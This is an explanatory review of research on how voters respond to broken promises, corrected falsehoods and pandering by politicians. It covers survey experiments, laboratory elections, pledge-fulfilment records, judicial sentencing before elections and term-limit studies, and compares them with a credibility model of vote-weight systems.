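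Respondents knew almost nothing about Clark except one vote. In *When Do Broken Campaign Promises Matter?*, Zoizner and Amsalem compared reactions to an invented politician and to famous ones, in four experiments with 7,030 participants in the United States and Israel. Participants read that a leader had either kept or broken a promise, then rated his handling of that issue and his overall job performance. The table shows how much lower people on the leader's own side of politics rated him after a broken promise than after a kept one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

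| Leader and promise | Participants | Handling of the issue | Overall job approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden or Trump, real promises on immigration | 1,821 | −0.12 | close to 0 |
| Netanyahu, real promises on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict | 1,354 | −0.17 | close to 0 |
| Biden or Trump, invented promise on natural disasters | 1,913 | −0.25 | close to 0 |
| Invented governor, invented promise on infrastructure | 1,942 | −0.44 | −0.34 |

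People accepted that the famous leaders had done badly on the issue, but their overall opinion of them hardly changed, probably because they already knew so much about these men that one more fact made little difference. In the model of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, a lie reduces a veteran's credibility by the same proportion as a newcomer's.

In almost every comparison, supporters and opponents penalised a broken promise about equally, although Zoizner and Amsalem had expected voters to go easier on their own side. When a real leader had broken a promise, supporters agreed more strongly than opponents did that keeping one's word is separate from doing the job well. In the two American experiments with real leaders, supporters also found more excuses, such as that all politicians do it. These differences were small, at 0.05 to 0.07 on the same scale, and in three of the four experiments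 the questions about separating the two were not a reliable measure.

Party loyalty may matter more among a politician's opponents than among supporters. Bonilla ran two survey experiments, on immigration and human trafficking, for *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*. Respondents from the politician's party distinguished between kept and broken promises, while those from the other party did not. If opponents judge a politician the same either way, she loses nothing with them by breaking a promise. Respondents also took promises into account when asked about accountability, but not when asked whether they approved of the politician, and Zoizner and Amsalem's participants made much the same distinction.

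Much larger experiments with real government pledges support one feature of the credibility rule: a lie lowers credibility far more than an honest vote raises it. Naurin, Soroka and Markwat (2019), in *Asymmetric Accountability*, surveyed 13,000 people near the start of a government's term and 10,000 in the middle of one. Broken pledges often affected respondents' view of the government more than fulfilled ones did. But fulfilling a pledge could also lose the government more support among people who opposed the pledge than it gained among those who favoured it. The credibility rule cannot produce this second effect, because under it a kept promise never lowers a representative's credibility, even among voters who hated the promise.

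All these studies measure opinions rather than votes. In *Making Policies Matter*, Cruz, Keefer and colleagues came closer to testing how people vote. They studied two consecutive mayoral elections in the Philippines, where vote buying is widespread, asking the candidates for their promises and passing these on to randomly chosen voters. Voters who learned the current promises were more likely to choose the candidate whose policies were closest to their own preferences. Those who also learned the promises from the previous election rewarded incumbents who had kept them. Sun and colleagues assume that every voter always has this information.

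### Corrected falsehoods

A politician who gets a statistic wrong may sincerely hold the position it supports, so the error isn't necessarily pandering. But fact-checking experiments can reveal how a penalty builds up, because they show voters several falsehoods by the same politician.

*Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) used real statements by two Australian party leaders, Labor's Bill Shorten and the Liberals' Malcolm Turnbull. Shorten, for example, falsely claimed that nine in ten Australians commute for more than 90 minutes a day, when fewer than two in ten do. Each of the 370 participants in the final sample saw four false statements by one leader, along with either one or four true ones. They rated the leader, read a fact-check of each statement and rated him again.

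The corrections greatly reduced belief in the false statements, and they worked just as well when the speaker came from the participant's preferred side. Support for the leader did not change significantly when four true statements accompanied the four false ones. When only one true statement did, feelings towards the leader fell from 0.48 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not participants favoured his party. Participants who revised their belief in the false statements most also tended to withdraw the most support, although the correlation was moderate (0.35).

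Swire-Thompson, Ecker and colleagues (2019), in *They Might Be a Liar But They're My Liar*, ran a similar experiment in the United States with statements by Donald Trump or Bernie Sanders. Again, participants' feelings toward the politician did not change when true and false statements were evenly mixed, and worsened when most statements were false. But this time the drop was tiny, which Aird and colleagues put at 0.02, from 0.45 to 0.43. Supporters of the two parties reacted similarly.

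Aird and colleagues find the contrast remarkable because some of Trump's falsehoods were much more serious than anything the Australians said. They suggest that American politics is more polarised, and that many participants already rated the politician they opposed so low that their rating could hardly drop further. Swire-Thompson's explanation is simpler. In Northeastern University's *Learning that Bernie Sanders or Donald Trump lied doesn’t change supporters’ opinions*, a news report on the study of 1,500 people, she says that people expect little honesty from politicians.

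The median participant finished the Australian survey in eight minutes, so the corrections were still fresh in participants' minds when they gave their second rating. Participants also could not skip the fact-checks, which people can easily do at home. The effect may well fade before polling day. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) describes a study that questioned voters twice around the 2017 British general election and found that correcting a false campaign claim worked in the short term. Aird and colleagues think, though they did not test it, that people might forget the details of a correction but remember that the politician was often wrong. The loss of support would then last longer than the corrected belief.

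### Elections played for money

In laboratory elections, participants win or lose real money depending on whom they elect and whether that person keeps her word. In *An Experimental Investigation of Election Promises*, Born, van Eck and Johannesson (2017) let politicians make non-binding promises about how they would split a sum between themselves and their group. Larger promises raised voters' expectations and won votes up to a point, but voters did not believe very high ones. Their doubt was justified, because the amounts politicians gave followed a similar pattern. This limit on what voters believed resembles the largest credible promise in the model of Aragonès and colleagues.

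Voters punished politicians who had broken a promise at the next election. This held even when Born and colleagues controlled for how much the politician had contributed, or how much voters expected her to contribute in future. Voters therefore seem to have punished broken promises partly for their own sake, like the voters in Sun and colleagues' study. Politicians also kept their promises more often when they could stand again.

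Many people keep promises even without that incentive. In *Elections and Deceptions*, Corazzini, Kube and colleagues divided 210 students in Bonn into groups of two candidates and five voters. The candidates promised to share part of a 450-token budget, worth 18 euros, with the voters. There was only one election and everyone was anonymous, so the winner could keep the whole budget without consequences. Candidates still fulfilled about 60% of their promises on average, whereas standard theory predicts that the winner would keep everything.

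Corazzini and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. When a die decided the winner, candidates promised less and gave less. When voters chose the winner but candidates could make no promises, voters did as badly as with the die. Competition therefore helped voters by leading candidates to make larger promises, which they felt some obligation to keep. Candidates also gave more when more of the group had voted for them, perhaps because giving less would have let more people down.

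A reputation can add to this sense of obligation only if voters find out whether officials kept their promises. In *Selection vs. accountability*, Feltovich and Giovannoni (2015) had groups repeatedly elect an official who could keep part of a common fund. They varied how much future periods mattered and whether candidates could make promises. Lang and Schudy (2020), who built on this design in *(Dis)honesty and the Value of Transparency for Campaign Promises*, report that voters in the earlier experiment responded to current promises and to whether the incumbent had kept previous ones. In their own experiment, only some groups could see whether the incumbent had kept her promise.

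When voters could not check promises, candidates made more generous ones and broke them more often. In those conditions, officials also kept more of the money for themselves, and incumbents won re-election less often. Voters suffered less if they could observe the economic circumstances behind the official's decision. Large majorities agreed under every arrangement that promises ought to be kept, so secrecy affected what candidates did much more than what people thought was right. Checking a politician's record is therefore useful even if voters never punish anyone, because it leads candidates to make promises modest enough to be believed.

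Penalties can't remove all dishonesty, though. In *Elections, Ability, and Candidate Honesty*, Woon and Kanthak (2016) asked candidates in a laboratory experiment to describe their qualifications for a task. High rewards for winning led candidates to exaggerate, but even when their interests matched the voters' completely, only about half told the truth. Pandering in office may be harder to produce in a laboratory than false claims. Corazzini and colleagues mention an experiment by Woon that found no evidence of such pandering.

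These elections simplify politics in ways that make voters more likely to penalise a broken promise. Every voter wants more money, and a broken promise can be measured as a single number. In the town example, however, breaking the promise on the rent cap pleases voter E.

### Suspicion without proof

The signalling models suggest that voters may discount a popular position before anyone has caught the candidate lying. Some evidence for this comes from experiments on party endorsements, which normally draw a party's supporters towards a policy. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three survey experiments that endorsements had significantly less influence when people also read that the party had taken its position because of lobbyists or campaign donors, even though the party had said nothing false. But the experiments measured people's views of the policy rather than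 their votes, and the party was trying to please donors rather than voters.

In *Pandering Politics?*, Christiani and Muhammad tested more directly whether voters suspect politicians of pandering, in an experiment with about 400 Black Americans. They expected participants to see explicit appeals to Black voters from White politicians as pandering, unless a prominent Black figure endorsed the politician. The results contradicted this. One experiment of this size can't settle the matter, but it suggests that voters don't automatically distrust a candidate who says what they would like to hear.

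### The size of the penalty

Sun and colleagues assume that each exposed lie reduces a representative's credibility by 5% or 10%. The experiments did not measure credibility in this sense, but we can make a rough comparison by treating each rating as if it fell by a fixed percentage with every lie. For Clark, the baseline is the vague candidate who cast the same unwelcome vote, which removes the effect of the vote itself. The fact-check figures come from the groups that saw four false statements and one true one.

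| Politician and experiment | Rating | Without or before exposure | After | Implied loss per lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Clark (Schneider and Thomson) | Liking, 0 to 10 | 4.89 | 4.37 | 11% |
| Gary Clark (Schneider and Thomson) | Keeps his promises, 0 to 10 | 5.03 | 3.98 | 21% |
| Shorten or Turnbull (Aird and colleagues) | Feelings, 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 5% |
| Trump or Sanders (Swire-Thompson and colleagues) | Feelings, 0 to 1 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1% |

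The assumed rates are therefore plausible for an unknown politician and for the Australian leaders, but much too high for famous Americans. If each lie reduced credibility by only 1% in the model, a representative who broke all nine of her promises in a term would still have a credibility of 0.91, just enough to keep every approval. Established politicians may therefore have more freedom to pander than newcomers.

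The assumed reward for honesty fits the Australian results badly. Under the milder version of the rule, four lies and four honest votes would lower credibility by about 18%, but support hardly changed in the group that saw an even mix of true and false statements. If it did not change at all, both groups' results would fit a rule in which each lie lowers credibility by about 7% and each confirmed truth raises it by about 7%. Sun and colleagues assume that a confirmed truth raises it by only 0.3%. In their simulations, a candidate who copies the majority also announces a nearly even mix of true and false positions, so voters like those in the Australian sample might barely penalise her.

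Naurin and colleagues, by contrast, found that broken pledges often count for more than kept ones. The results may differ because almost everyone counts a fact-checker's "correct" in a politician's favour, while a kept pledge is unwelcome to those who opposed it. Pandering is closer to making pledges than to making factual claims, so the even balance in the Australian experiment probably overstates how easily a panderer could make up for her lies.

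It is also unclear how many votes politicians would lose from any of these drops in voters' feelings towards them. A voter who likes a politician a little less may still prefer her to the alternative, and Aird and colleagues say nobody yet knows how far a voter's feelings must fall before they change their vote.

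## Records of real politicians: who misreports, who keeps promises and who pays

Janezic and Gallego (2020), in *Eliciting preferences for truth-telling in a survey of politicians*, measured lying among people who had already won elections. They surveyed 816 Spanish mayors and asked each to flip a coin in private. Only mayors who said the coin landed heads would receive a personalised report on the survey's results. About 68% said heads.

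Nobody can say which mayors lied, because an honest mayor also has an even chance of flipping heads. As *Do truth-telling oaths improve honesty in crowd-working?* explains, this kind of game reveals lying only across a large group. If all 816 mayors had been honest, about 50% would have reported heads, give or take two percentage points. The actual figure was 18 points higher, which suggests that about 18% of all the mayors lied. Only the half who flipped tails could gain by lying, so roughly 36% of that half lied. The share was probably higher among those who wanted the report, because a mayor with no interest in it had no reason to lie.

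Mayors do not appear unusually dishonest by this measure. In *General Belief in a Just World Is Positively Associated with Dishonest Behavior*, a psychology study of about 500 people, 63% reported the winning side of a coin, as did 77% of an earlier online sample. The prizes differed, so the comparison is rough.

Janezic and Gallego also found that mayors who reported heads were about eight percentage points more likely to win re-election, and suggested that dishonesty might help politicians stay in office. The evidence for this is weak. About 130 of the 758 mayors in the comparison did not stand again, and those who had reported heads were slightly more likely to stand. Among the 627 who stood, the gap is six points with a standard error of four, so chance could explain it. They report a significant link among these mayors only when the calculation lets the link vary with the mayor's previous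 winning margin, and that figure describes mayors who had barely won rather than mayors in general.

The comparison could also understate a real advantage. If 36% of mayors are willing to lie, they make up only about half of those who reported heads, and the rest are honest mayors who flipped heads. A six-point gap between mayors who reported heads and those who reported tails would then mean a gap of about 11 points between willing liars and honest mayors.

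Even a firm link would not show that lying wins votes. The voters never heard about the coin, and the lie had nothing to do with policy. Mayors who badly want to stay in office may both campaign harder and lie more readily. Members of Spain's two largest parties lied more often than other mayors, and a large party can help its candidates in many ways unrelated to honesty.

### How many pledges parties keep

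Election manifestos provide evidence about promises that voters could read. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries with what governments did afterwards. An earlier manuscript (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and gives more detail.

In the manuscript, parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 5,044 of their 8,547 pledges, or 59%. Promises to leave a policy as it was are easier to keep, and parties kept 89% of those, compared with 56% of their promises of change. The standard is also generous, since a party that promised to cut a tax from 20% to 15% but cut it only to 17.5% would get credit. Still, the public expects worse. In 31 of 33 countries surveyed, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try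 to keep their promises.

Parties that governed alone kept far more pledges than parties in coalitions. The last column of the table applies the manuscript's estimates to a set of pledges of which a single-party majority government would fulfil 80%, holding the economy, time in office and other conditions equal.

| Type of government | Example | Pledges at least partly fulfilled in the example | Estimated rate under equal conditions |
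|---|---|---|---|
| One party with a majority | United Kingdom, 1974–1997 | 86% | 80% |
| One party without a majority | Sweden, 1994–2006 | 87% | 85% |
| Coalition with a majority | Sweden, 2006–2010 | 68% | 58% |
| Coalition without a majority | – | – | 53% |

The difference between the first two rows is not reliable, and the last row is based on only three governments. In the United States, presidents' parties fulfilled a little over 60% of their pledges, about the same share as some coalition parties.

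Within a coalition, a party's odds of fulfilling a pledge were 85% higher if it held the post of prime minister, and nearly twice as high if a coalition partner had made a similar pledge. Controlling the relevant ministry made no clear difference.

### Why sincere parties break pledges

Much of this pattern comes from obstacles rather than dishonesty. Before the 1994 Dutch election, the Labour Party promised to raise welfare payments in line with private-sector wages, while the Liberals promised to freeze them. The two parties then governed together, and Labour partly got its way. Even if both parties had been sincere, they could not both have kept their promises.

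Keeping promises also depends on money and legal powers. Thomson and colleagues found that governments fulfilled more pledges when the economy was growing and when they stayed in office longer. *Do regional governments fulfill fewer election promises than national governments?* finds that provincial parties in Quebec keep a smaller share of their promises than Canada's federal parties, partly because the province shares powers and money with the federal government.

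Parties also make promises that they know they will probably not keep. US Republicans regularly pledged a constitutional amendment to ban abortion, although passing one would have required unrealistically large majorities in both houses of Congress. Thomson and colleagues suggest that such pledges show commitment to loyal supporters and leave room for bargaining. The pledge may be an honest statement of what the party wants, even though a voter who takes it as a forecast will be wrong. In the terms of Sun and colleagues' model, the platform would then match the party's true positions, but the outcome would look like a broken promise.

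A kept pledge is weak evidence of sincerity. In the model of Aragonès and colleagues, a candidate carries out a policy she promised but dislikes, because she wants to protect her reputation. Manifesto studies would count this promise as fulfilled.

The odds of fulfilling a pledge were about half as high for parties governing for the first time as for incumbents, which suggests some carelessness with promises. Thomson and colleagues suggest that a party that doesn't expect to govern has less reason to avoid promises that are hard to carry out. But new governing parties may also be less skilled at getting laws passed.

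Pledge studies also miss the vaguest campaign talk, so their figures leave out pandering that relies on it. A promise to govern with "respect for families" does not count as a pledge, because no evidence could show whether the party had kept it.

### Judges, presidents and the approach of an election

If an official decides differently as an election approaches, the election is probably influencing her, whatever her private views. Sincere changes of mind can happen at any time, so across many officials they should not cluster before elections.

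Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied 22,095 sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery in Pennsylvania in the 1990s. Trial judges there face a yes-or-no public vote every ten years, with no opponent. A judge about to face this vote gave sentences roughly three to four months longer than one who had just won a term, after allowing for the crime, the defendant's record and other features of the case. The median sentence was about a year. Huber and Gordon attribute a total of 1,818 to 2,705 years of imprisonment to the approach of elections.

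They attribute this to what voters hear. If a judge is too lenient and the offender commits another crime, police unions, victims' groups and reporters will publicise the case. Excessive sentences rarely become news, because nearly all convicts complain about their punishment. One notorious case can therefore end a career, as when a Chicago judge lost an election in 1986 after acquitting a man accused of attacking a police officer.

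Other officials are unlikely to have caused the pattern. Prosecutors also face elections, but they serve four-year terms. Judges in the same district come up for re-election in different years, so a crackdown by the local prosecutor would affect judges at every stage of their terms.

Judges often know more about a case than the voters they try to please. Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a sentence wanted a harsher one, but far fewer did after reading a detailed account of the proceedings. Sentencing to please such voters resembles the popular but possibly mistaken decisions in Maskin and Tirole's model. However, the sentencing records do not show which sentences were right, so judges may be too harsh before an election or too lenient after it.

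Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data and found that judges with a record of severe sentences became more lenient before elections, while those with a record of light ones became more severe. Huber and Gordon, by contrast, had estimated that even the harshest judges added more than two months. They inferred harshness from a judge's age, sex and experience as a prosecutor, while Cohen and colleagues used past sentences, which are closer to what gives a judge her reputation.

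The effect is also far from universal. Dippel and Poyker (2019), in *How Common are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing?*, analysed severe crimes in ten states and confirmed that sentences rose before elections in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, but found little evidence of this in the other six states with elected judges. Small samples may explain some of these results, since Georgia had only 2,433 cases, but Tennessee had 20,515, more than Pennsylvania. The effect tended to be stronger where more donors gave to judges' campaigns and more incumbents faced challengers, so an uncontested election may put little pressure on a judge.

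Canes-Wrone and Shotts (2004) compared presidents' budget proposals with opinion polls on 235 issues between 1972 and 1999. According to Newswise, presidents agreed with the public 51% of the time overall, more than 90% of the time on health, crime and Social Security, and 32% of the time on defence and foreign aid. They followed public opinion more closely when an election was near.

A president's popularity was related to whether he took the popular side only when an election was near. Among presidents with approval ratings below 50%, those with higher ratings were then more likely to take that side, while above 60% those with higher ratings were less likely to. The model in which officials pander mainly in close races predicts this pattern. But only six presidents held office in those years, and we cannot tell from the polls whether a president who moves towards the public before an election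 is pandering or has accepted that voters should decide.

### Politicians who cannot run again

Term limits allow a more direct test, because they remove the next election. Earlier studies compared officials in their last permitted term with others, but officials who reach that term may be unusually able. Fouirnaies and Hall, in *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, avoided this problem by measuring how each American state legislator's behaviour changed in her last permitted term and subtracting the change among colleagues who could still run. Their data cover about 780,000 bills and 16 million individual votes.

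Legislators who could not run again introduced fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. But their voting did not become systematically more extreme or more moderate, and interest groups' ratings of them on particular issues did not clearly shift either.

If legislators had been voting against their own views to please moderate voters, their votes should have become more extreme once they had nothing to fear from those voters. Their votes did not become more extreme, which is evidence against widespread pandering of this kind in state legislatures. This result also somewhat supports Sun and colleagues' assumption that representatives vote according to their true positions throughout their time in office, and it agrees with the earlier evidence from close US House races.

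This evidence has three limitations. Few voters know how their state legislator votes, so state legislators may have had little reason to pander, unlike presidents and governors. A legislator in her last term may also still want another office or need her party's goodwill, and continue to vote with that in mind. Finally, the study compares earlier votes with later ones, not with campaign platforms, so a candidate who campaigned on false positions but voted sincerely from her first day in office would show no change.

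### Whether voters punish broken pledges at the polls

Experiments have repeatedly found that people think less of a politician who breaks a promise. Evidence from actual elections is more limited. Studies of single economic pledges in particular countries found no sign that voters punished parties for breaking them.

*Retrospective pledge voting* (Matthieß, 2020) looked at parties' whole records in 14 countries and found that governing parties did better at the next election if they had fulfilled more of their pledges. The share of pledges kept varies widely. The British Conservatives kept more than 90% of theirs between 1987 and 1992, while Austria's far-right Freedom Party enacted only 24% after entering government following the 1999 election.

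The link was no stronger when voters could more easily tell which party was responsible for a decision, so they do not seem to excuse a party whose coalition partners blocked its pledges. If so, they penalise failure as well as dishonesty, and a sincere junior partner may lose more votes over its broken pledges than a dishonest party that governs alone.

Economic growth and government competence could both make the link between keeping promises and winning votes look stronger than it is. Growth helps governments fulfil pledges, and voters also reward governments for growth itself, so any study has to separate the two effects. A capable government may keep more promises and win more votes because it is capable, even if few voters follow its pledges.

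It is also hard to tell from election results whether voters react more to broken promises than to kept ones. When a party's record is measured as the percentage of pledges it kept, each additional kept pledge is also one fewer broken pledge, so the reward for keeping promises can't be separated from the punishment for breaking them. The best evidence that voters react more to broken pledges comes from surveys by Naurin and colleagues, which measured opinions rather than votes. In a later book, Matthieß adds that citizens who already distrust parties punish broken pledges more severely. Populist parties can therefore win over sceptical voters by publicising a single broken promise, even when the government has kept most of the others.

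The number of politicians who lose office is a poor measure of how well the threat of losing it deters lying, because if the threat deterred every lie, no one would lose office for lying. Huber and Gordon point out that judges nearly always keep their posts, which could mean either that they ignore voters or that they obey them completely.

### Lies, compromises and changes of mind

All these records share a difficulty that the models avoid by assumption. In a model, the candidate's true positions are a list that the researcher wrote down. In real politics, nobody else can read that list. Suppose the town's councillor promises a rent cap and then votes against it. Voters see the same two facts in each of these cases:

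| What happened | Her view during the campaign | Evidence that could help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| She lied | Against the cap | Private messages, or earlier votes against similar caps |
| She changed her mind | For the cap | New information that reached her after the election |
| She compromised | For the cap | A deal in which colleagues backed something else she had promised |

Even this evidence may be misleading, because a lying councillor can point to an engineer's report or a convenient deal, and a sincere one may have no documents to prove that she changed her mind.

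The overall fulfilment rate of 59% doesn't show how many pledges are sincere. All of them could be, with obstacles preventing parties from fulfilling 41%. The rate would also be about 59% if 26% of pledges were insincere and never carried out, while parties fulfilled 80% of the sincere ones. Or half could be insincere, if parties fulfilled 78% of their sincere pledges and, to protect their reputations, 40% of the insincere ones.

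Each of these methods therefore measures something close to pandering, but not pandering itself. The coin flip detects lies, but not lies about policy. Pledge records show what parties delivered, but not what they wanted. Changes in behaviour before an election show that officials respond to voters, but not which decisions the officials believed in.

There is even less real-world evidence for adjustable voting weights. No published study appears to have tested whether a real system of this kind reduces pandering, and the results for FRD come from mathematics and simulations. A useful test would need a council that publishes its candidates' platforms and lets residents move their weight between votes. Researchers could then compare how much weight councillors lose after breaking a promise with how much they lose after an equally unpopular vote that they had announced in advance. The difference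 would measure the penalty for breaking the promise, but it would not show whether the councillor had lied.
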